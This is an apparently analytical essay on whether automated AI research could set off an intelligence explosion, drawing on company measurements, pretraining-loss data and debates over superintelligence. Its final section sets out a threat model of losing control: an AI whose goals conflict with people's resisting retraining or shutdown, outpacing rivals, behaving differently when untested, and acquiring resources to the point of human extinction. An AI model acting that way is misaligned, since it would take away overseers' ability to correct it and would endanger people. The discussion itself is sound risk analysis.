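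The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithms are not improving that quickly, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

The figure of 6.5 is based on how much extra computing power improves a model, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect. But some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. He expects this to weaken the loop only slightly, because he guesses that companies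 measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the benefit of scale would show up in their measurements. He asks companies to publish the data that would test his guess.

### How much of progress comes from algorithms

The loop depends on algorithms, so it matters how much they have contributed to recent progress. Outsiders usually estimate this by taking the total improvement in models and subtracting the part that extra computing power would explain. If they overestimate how much computing power was used, they will underestimate how much the algorithms contributed.

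This seems to have happened. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the growth in capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has access to figures that outsiders can only estimate. He says that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies, the return to research may be higher than 1, which would lower the 15% threshold. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his account doesn't support the idea that researchers could do without experiments.

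"Algorithms" in this sense includes better training data, which may account for most of the gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of typical designs and typical public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the split could differ for a leading model. If it is similar, an AI that was brilliant at designing networks but poor at producing training data would speed up only the smaller part of algorithmic progress.

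### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's most detailed figures are in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines don't necessarily mean more progress, and Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

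They also describe a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast, but comparing the two models is fair because they faced the same task.

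Claude also did well on a more open-ended problem. In April 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

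Mythos Preview's 64% win rate against researchers at choosing the next step is limited evidence of good judgement, because it comes from 129 moments when the researchers were known to have taken a wrong turn. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The answers were judged by another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 had a 51% win rate, so Mythos Preview is a real improvement, but Claude isn't generally better than Anthropic's researchers at directing research.

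More recent figures show people handing larger pieces of work to AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. Agent hours are a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend a whole day on something useless.

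Success rates are more informative. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and had an AI system judge whether the agents had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but the agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. In the six months before the post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

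The rise in success rates is useful evidence that AI is becoming more helpful in research, because the tasks are real. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they have learned what agents are good at, success would rise even with the same model. The success rates would instead understate the improvement if researchers have started handing over harder tasks. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex work, which makes an understatement somewhat more likely, though they still made minimal use of agents for high-level planning.

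Agents also still fail at some tasks that people can do. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 couldn't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If people still have to find out why training runs fail, that work could take up more and more of the time that AI saves elsewhere.

### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

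AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure no longer applies. But programmers could easily still be making the same mistake. Watching an agent produce code feels fast, and people may forget the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. They also can't observe how long the task would have taken without AI.

The fourfold speed-up that Cunningham and colleagues used is a self-report of this kind. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. That restriction was sensible because it excludes minor jobs that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Even so, Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a METR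 survey of technical workers published in May 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The two groups did different work with different tools, so the surveys don't contradict each other, but they show that self-reported gains depend heavily on who is asked.

A correct estimate of the speedup in one activity can also overstate the speedup in research as a whole. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of less than 1.8. Anthropic has already run into this effect, known as Amdahl's law, as its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

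### The break in the loss record

Data on the models themselves avoid the problems of self-reports. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from the ability to predict, and so to compress, a very large body of text, and that the company's other techniques mainly make use of this ability.

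Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should have slowed instead, since each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power.

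The break looks large, but it may have little to do with AI doing research. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem with a model known as Spud. The model appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve steepened because OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had.

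The timing fits well, though a backlog of ideas alone may not be enough. The logarithm now falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old rate. But the old rate was low because pretraining had stalled, and a larger training run could explain what the backlog doesn't. If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should flatten once the backlog is used up, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep it steep. Nine months of data is too little to tell which is happening.

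Pretraining loss also misses a good deal of progress, including any from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those that predicted text equally well, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies too, about half of their progress wouldn't appear in the loss record.

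Conversely, OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its trend, but its scores on general measures of capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so the final scores could hide improvements in the pretrained model. METR offered this only as a hypothesis, and until somebody tests it, a sevenfold change in the fall of the loss shouldn't be read as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

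### Has progress sped up?

As late as 30 November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. He argued that progress had followed smooth scaling laws and was getting more expensive.

His evidence did not fully support his conclusion. He drew his smooth curve by putting the growth of computing power into a standard scaling formula, so it would have been smooth even if progress in algorithms had been accelerating. He also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of exam questions, had shrunk from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But the best models were already close to 100%, so their scores had little room to rise.

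Progress on several measures had already sped up before he wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three of its four measures show the acceleration. It does not appear in the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such conditions.

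People caused most of that acceleration, since AI agents in 2024 were too weak to contribute much. El Louadi was therefore right on a narrower point, that no system had kept improving itself without human direction. That is still true in December 2026. People at both Anthropic and OpenAI choose the research goals and judge the results.

Anthropic's models began improving faster later, in late 2025, when coding agents had become useful, and many people concluded that the agents were the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts this. The growth rate of each company's ECI scores roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's a year or so later. If reasoning models explain the change at OpenAI, Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted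 METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained a much better model and then used it for research, but with so few models, several explanations fit the data.

Evidence published since the start of September nevertheless points towards a stronger loop. OpenAI's agents now succeed more often at research tasks, its pretraining has sped up, and Kaplan's figures suggest that research improves algorithms more than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The gain from one more ECI point is therefore probably above 9% by now. Nobody has shown that it has reached the threshold, because companies were also adding chips, staff and new training methods, and no published figure separates AI's contribution from the effects of those additions.

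### The missing measurements

The companies already have most of the missing numbers. Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and Clark, want governments to consider making companies report them in a standard form to officials and independent auditors. To help estimate the return to research, companies would report how they divide their spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. To help detect the start of an explosion, they would report what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving. They would also report how much experiments and long training runs slow them down.

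Even full reports of this kind would leave *x* uncertain, because a company that buys more chips and adopts a better model in the same month can't tell which one helped. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could run one by giving some teams a new model a month before the others and comparing their progress. They also suggest a cheaper option, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The survey would again rely on guesses, but managers who control budgets have at least had to think about the choice between researchers and computing power.

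### Forecasts of automated research

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters (Cunningham et al.). They answered before agents were doing a large share of the companies' research, so they might well give higher figures today.

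Anthropic co-founder Clark was bolder in May 2026, putting the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He knows his company's unpublished results, but he also stands to gain if people believe its technology is about to become far more powerful.

Clark's forecast and the panel's are about different events, so someone could consistently give Clark's event 60% and the panel's 20%. An AI could train its successor from start to finish without progress speeding up, if experiments and training runs took as long as before. Progress could also triple in speed while people still made a few important decisions.

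Other recent forecasts fall around the same time. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI can complete research projects that would take people months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, nine months before Clark's date.

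## How much more could an artificial god do than many artificial geniuses?

Most forecasts of automated AI research describe an artificial genius, a system that can do the work of a very good researcher and that a company can copy. How much further progress would matter depends on what a system far above human level could do that millions of copies of a genius couldn't. Amodei expects the difference to be modest, because the outside world delays most important projects, however intelligent the people or machines working on them. His critics expect a much more intelligent system to find ways around most of those delays.

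### Amodei's country of geniuses

In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei said that AI could transform medicine without being "the full Machine God". He doubted that such a machine would be "that much more effective at these things than the 100 million geniuses". He said that intelligence has an extremely high ceiling in chess or Go, but that in biology somebody eventually has to try things and then get a medicine through the regulatory system.

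Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, bases this view on an idea from economics. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. He suggests treating intelligence in the same way and asking about its marginal return, meaning how much a little more of it helps with a given task. The return falls when something else is in short supply, and he lists five things that often are:

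- Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments slow changes down.
- Physics sets limits, for example on how densely anyone can pack transistors onto a chip.

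Chaos is the clearest case of diminishing returns. If small errors in a weather forecast grow tenfold every five days, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 15 days, and a million times more accurately by only 30. A very intelligent system couldn't change that, though it might be better at finding plans that work whatever the weather.

Despite these limits, Amodei thinks AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also expects AI to get around many of the limits in time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He has in mind a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

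In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines 50 million artificial geniuses who think ten times as fast as we do. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to try. Doubting that an artificial god could do much more is therefore no reason to feel safe. Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), has grown sceptical that the AI safety debate should centre on a system that becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes some threshold.

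Some of Amodei's limits also apply only to an AI that respects them. He told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society. The pace he expects on Earth depends partly on AI improving human society humanely. A hostile system could ignore the rules on clinical trials, but its cell cultures would still grow at the same speed.

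### A ten-year project

A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a research project takes ten years, of which four go on thinking and six on experiments. If AI thinks *s* times as fast as people, and its better insight makes a share *r* of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes

4/*s* + 6 × (1 − *r*) years

| | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
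| Thinking 100 times as fast | 2 weeks | 6 years | Just over 6 years |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Instant thinking and a third fewer experiments | 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Instant thinking and two thirds fewer experiments | 0 | 2 years | 2 years |

Going from very fast thinking to instant thinking saves two weeks, while removing another tenth of the experiments saves seven months. Fast geniuses would already have nearly all the benefit of thinking faster, so an artificial god could beat them by a wide margin only if it needed far fewer experiments.

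Artificial geniuses could remove some experiments too. Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a huge trial. The number of patients a trial needs is generally inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. If one drug needs a trial of 5,000 people, a drug with five times the effect needs about 200.

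But smaller trials aren't always shorter. A drug against ageing might take decades to test, unless a blood test could show within months whether it was working. Amodei thinks a reliable marker of this kind may be what research on ageing needs most. Researchers would have to show that the marker predicts how long people live. They might manage this with old blood samples from people whose later health is on record, or they might have to wait. How far insight can replace experiments depends on many details like this and will vary from field to field.

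A whole field can also speed up more than any single project in it, because laboratories can run many projects at once. This doesn't help when one project needs the results of another. Three projects that each depend on the one before take 30 years today, 18 with instant thinking, and 6 if insight also removes two thirds of the experiments. Only the 6-year case fits into the five to ten years that Amodei has in mind.

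His own estimates are consistent with something close to his critics' view. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, an average of at least 100 years of progress a year, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are compatible if the main obstacle is an initial delay while the first experiments run and companies build new equipment. A great many results could then arrive together. In that case, an artificial god would struggle to do much in its first year but might do a great deal by its fifth.

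### How few experiments could be enough?

Critics on LessWrong think that a superintelligence could do without most experiments. One argued that the best-known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so once we know them, experiments mainly reduce the computation we need. Others replied that the laws don't specify the starting conditions, so even with unlimited computing power, nobody could work out what a dog is from the laws alone. The critic agreed that a superintelligence would still have to collect some data, but thought that the amount people need is a poor guide to the amount it would need. This seems right, but it leaves open how many experiments a superintelligence could skip.

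Yudkowsky took a more extreme position in his essay *That Alien Message*, suggesting that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But it would not yet know that the hypothesis was true, because Newton's theory fits a falling apple just as well. Physicists needed other observations, such as the orbit of Mercury, to choose between the two theories.

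Even a perfect experimenter needs some minimum number of experiments. Suppose a disease has a thousand equally likely explanations and each experiment gives a yes or a no. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time might need 999 experiments. A perfect experimenter designs each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predict a yes, but still needs about ten, because ten halvings reduce a thousand possibilities to one. If each experiment takes six months, the researcher might need 500 years and the perfect experimenter about five.

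Researchers can get most of this saving without choosing experiments perfectly. One whose yes-or-no experiments split the possibilities 70 to 30 needs about 11 experiments on average, and one whose experiments split them 90 to 10 still needs only about 21. An artificial genius would therefore do nearly as well as an artificial god at choosing such experiments.

A god would have to gain its advantage in some other way. It might rule out 990 of the thousand explanations by reasoning from existing data, which would leave a perfect experimenter only three or four experiments. Or it might invent an instrument with a thousand distinguishable readings, so that a single measurement could identify the right explanation.

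The history of biology suggests that both kinds of gain are possible. According to Amodei, roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, may account for more than half of the field's progress. One such tool is CRISPR, a gene-editing method taken from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that system and had the necessary data since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes in general.

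This example supports high returns to intelligence, but it doesn't show that an artificial god is necessary. Biologists missed the use of CRISPR for 25 years because few of them were looking and none could read everything. A million artificial geniuses who had read the entire literature might well have found it in a week. The critics' case requires discoveries that are hidden in today's data and that no number of geniuses would find. Such discoveries may exist, but nobody can identify one in advance.

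Critics also argue that AI could speed up the experiments themselves. They expect human-like robots to run laboratories at least ten times as fast as people who follow an AI's instructions. That would shorten the time spent preparing samples and building equipment, but not the wait for a mouse to grow old. This speedup would also depend more on good engineering than on godlike intelligence.

### The village idiot and Einstein

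Yudkowsky's best-known argument that intelligence could go far beyond the cleverest humans is in his blog post *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws a long scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left-hand end, with the last two almost touching. People tend to picture a much shorter scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. When Yudkowsky showed his scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

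Yudkowsky's reason is that Einstein and the village idiot have brains of the same design, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is far more different. He adds that humans evolved to hunt and to argue over the meat, not to do physics. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, somebody who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 a month, which is far more than any scientist has.

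Yudkowsky compared the designs of brains, while Hofstadter may have been thinking of what people achieve. If both are right, a small difference in design separates someone who discovers general relativity from someone who can't follow it. Ability would then be very sensitive to design, which would support Yudkowsky's belief that better designs could go much further. One of the critics on LessWrong similarly argued that it would be odd if the limit of useful intelligence lay just above the best human thinkers, since people differ enormously in what they can think of even though all their brains are about three pounds of tissue running on 20 watts.

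If the human range is narrow, AI should cross it quickly, and in mathematics it has. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier. By September 2026, AI agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests for METR, AI is still far from crossing the whole range. Yudkowsky's line therefore describes progress in mathematics rather well, but AI hasn't advanced at the same pace in every kind of work.

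Showing that minds could be far better than Einstein's wouldn't settle the dispute with Amodei, who could accept this and still doubt how much they would achieve. Such a mind would have to wait just as long as Einstein would for a bacterial culture to grow.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's summary of the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

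Amodei's country of geniuses has speed and numbers. An artificial god would presumably need quality as well, so the comparison depends largely on whether speed and numbers can substitute for quality.

Greater numbers are the weakest substitute for greater intelligence. Someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Numbers help most when people can divide a task into independent parts. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported measuring scientific progress with four lists of important advances and finding that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the extra scientists seemed to have added almost nothing to the total number of advances.

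That reader blamed poor organisation, because scientists can read only a small part of what others publish. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments on it were fairly simple, but each of his own had to be much harder than the last. Copies of an artificial genius that share everything they learn could solve much of the problem of organisation, but if the remaining discoveries are simply very hard, better minds may be worth more than extra ones.

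The best argument that speed and numbers cannot make up for lower-quality intelligence is a comparison with chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees thinking a thousand times faster would not discover calculus. If an artificial god were as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, no number of human-level geniuses could replace it.

The comparison with chimpanzees may fail because people have writing and mathematics, which let them break a long argument into steps that one person can check. A patient student can follow a proof that only a genius could have found. People, unlike chimpanzees, may therefore be able to reach any idea given enough time and paper. But some ideas may be useless to anyone who can't hold all the parts in mind at once. Nobody has found a good way to test this, since we would have trouble recognising an idea we couldn't understand.

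The distinction may also be temporary. Bostrom argued that the three forms are good at different tasks but that each could eventually build the others. If so, a country of geniuses could build a god, provided one is possible. Amodei agrees that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but expects this to matter less than people imagine, because other factors will limit what the better systems can do.

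Several critics on LessWrong correctly complained that his essay gives no reason for AI to stay slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Unless capability runs into one of the lower ceilings, such as a shortage of training data, or people decide to stop, AI will probably advance beyond the level of artificial geniuses. But this criticism is about how intelligent AI will become, so it doesn't affect his argument about waiting for experiments.

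### Is there a single scale at all?

Talk of a mind "far above" ours assumes that minds can be ranked, which Kelly denies. He also rejects "thinkism", his name for the belief that enough thinking can solve a problem without experiments, and Amodei largely agrees with him. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that a survey collected around 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two quite alike. He argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises Bostrom's book for paying too little attention to what intelligence is.

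A good reply is that one system can be more capable than another even without a single scale of ability. If an AI is better than a person at all of twenty abilities, such as proving theorems, planning and persuading, it is more capable however we weight them. The objection matters when the AI is better at some abilities and worse at others, as today's AI systems are, because the ranking then depends on which abilities we care about. An artificial god would have to be better than humanity at every ability that people could use to correct it, which is a demanding but clear condition.

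Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems in many different fields. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether it is one thing, but doesn't try to settle the question. His argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence either, since anyone can ask whether a better planner or a better mathematician would finish a particular project sooner.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding raises a different objection in *Reflections on Intelligence*. He argues that people use the word "intelligence" for both the mental abilities of a single brain and the ability to achieve goals. The ability to achieve goals comes mostly from tools, institutions and knowledge that many people have built up over generations. A person alone in a forest is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee, and nobody could make a computer chip without thousands of suppliers. A mind with much better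 mental abilities would therefore not automatically be much better at achieving goals.

Vinding's argument is strong against the idea that one brilliant program could quickly overpower the world from a basement, but weaker against AI that starts with most of humanity's written knowledge and access to its tools, as today's systems do. It also gives no reason to expect limits on a large population of AIs that build their own tools and institutions. If power comes mostly from collaboration and accumulated knowledge, a country of geniuses might get most of the power people imagine a god would have.

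### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

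That amounts to 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. If the agents thought 10 to 100 times as fast as people, as Amodei assumes powerful AI will, their total would equal 4,400 to 44,000 years of human work. But each agent had time for at most the equivalent of about five months to four and a half years of thinking, depending on its speed. On these figures, a mathematician could have thought for as long as any one of the agents, but no mathematics department could have matched the total.

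The result therefore fits Amodei's picture of many fast geniuses, and it shows that they can do things people might have expected only of a god. Speed and numbers explain the success if thousands of agents tried variations on known methods until one worked. But quality may also have played a part, since the decisive step could have been an idea that no human mathematician would have had.

A dispute over credit makes this harder to judge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents mainly carried it out. In November, as Terence Tao reported, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up even without an outside force. So two people working with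 AI went further than OpenAI's published result.

AI also spends less time waiting in mathematics than in any other field. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so an agent can find out within moments that an idea has failed and try another. If the ten-year project were in mathematics and consisted entirely of thinking, working 100 times as fast would shorten it to about five weeks, whereas the project that needs experiments would still take just over six years. A person can therefore be astonished by AI's progress in mathematics and consistently expect much slower progress in medicine.

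### Biology, engineering and politics

The closest thing in biology to the success in mathematics is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which Amodei calls a proof of principle. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes, so AI has replaced a very large share of the experiments for this one task. But AlphaFold can do this because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that researchers had determined through experiments over about fifty years.

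Biologists could test whether better minds need fewer experiments by giving successive AI models the same laboratory and unsolved questions, then counting the experiments each model needs to reach an answer that holds up. The results would favour Amodei's critics if the number kept falling as the models got far beyond the best human scientists, and Amodei if it levelled off near what those scientists need. The test would need a good supply of questions, because each would have to be new to every model.

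Engineering lies between mathematics and biology. AI can test software and many features of a chip design on a computer, so progress there could be nearly as quick as in mathematics. Physical products are harder to test this way. An engineer can't use the Navier–Stokes proof to work out how much drag a particular wing will produce, and designers still check their simulations in wind tunnels. A company that invents a battery has to find out whether the battery will still work after ten years of use. It can speed up the test by heating the battery, but only if it knows that heat wears the battery out in the same way as time does.

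In politics, nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened with a different speech, and people change their behaviour when they find out somebody has predicted it. Amodei suspects the economy is a bit like a chaotic system that people have to manage in a mostly decentralised way. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to know enough about their customers to prove this wrong. Even so, predicting what shoppers will buy next week is much easier than predicting how a parliament will vote in five years.

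Long-range prediction matters less to a system competing with people for influence, because it only has to outperform them. Fifty million artificial lobbyists, investors and hackers that share everything they learn wouldn't need to forecast an election years ahead, because they could respond to each day's events faster than their human rivals.

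## Is there a threshold beyond which people lose control?

People can correct today's AI systems by retraining them, limiting what they can access or switching them off. Those who worry most about AI believe that, beyond some level of capability, a system could prevent all of this. Many of them also believe that a system could improve itself past that level before anyone noticed. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other.

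The level of intelligence at which people would lose control of an AI depends on the defences it faces and the authority it has been given. An AI that could defeat the computer security of 2026 might fail against defences that other AI systems had spent years improving. A much weaker AI could be impossible to stop if a government had put it in charge of the army. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates a system's intelligence from the actions it can carry out, given its permissions, tools and physical access. Even a brilliant system can do almost no damage if it can neither act nor communicate.

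### What the argument needs

For people to lose control suddenly and permanently, four things have to be true:

- The system's goals conflict with what people want, so it has a reason to resist correction.
- It has the means to resist, such as money, access to computers or influence over people.
- It is so far ahead that no rival, human or artificial, can stop it.
- Its capability jumps so far between one check and the next that it skips the stages at which people would have been alarmed.

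People can lose control of a particular AI system whenever its goals conflict with theirs and it has the means to resist them. If the system is also ahead of all its rivals, this becomes a problem for everyone, and if its capabilities increase in a large jump, people get no warning.

The four conditions aren't independent, because fast growth makes the means, the lead and the jump all more likely. A sceptic might give each condition an even chance and multiply to get 1 in 16, or about 6%, but that would underestimate the chance that all four hold. Suppose growth is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the means, the lead and the jump each have a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is 36.5%, rather than the 12.5% they would have if they were independent.

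A large jump in capability could lead to a loss of control without earlier warnings. Suppose a system can escape control at a capability of 100 and misbehaves in alarming but harmless ways between 50 and 100. If each new model is 1.5 times as capable as the last, a company that starts at 40 builds models at 60 and 90 before it reaches 135. If each is three times as capable, the company goes straight from 40 to 120. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.

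However, a company can test a model many times while training it, so a large jump between releases doesn't have to be a large jump between tests. Hastings-Woodhouse still thinks people could easily cross the threshold for an intelligence explosion without realising, because new models often have abilities that surprise their developers. Frequent tests would make this less likely, if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

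### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Soares explained their reasoning in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers adjust a modern AI automatically until it does well on its training tasks, rather than designing it piece by piece, and they don't understand the result well enough to know what it is aiming for.

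Soares argues that an AI that behaves well in training may care about people, or it may have other goals that happen to produce good behaviour there. He compares this with human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but once people had better technology, the same taste led them to fast food. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, and their descendants invented contraception. Someone watching early humans couldn't have predicted contraception from how many children they had.

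The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, more computers and more time to think, so systems with very different goals would all try to acquire them. A powerful AI that was indifferent to people would keep building until it left them no room to live. Soares says people would die as a side effect, like ants under a skyscraper.

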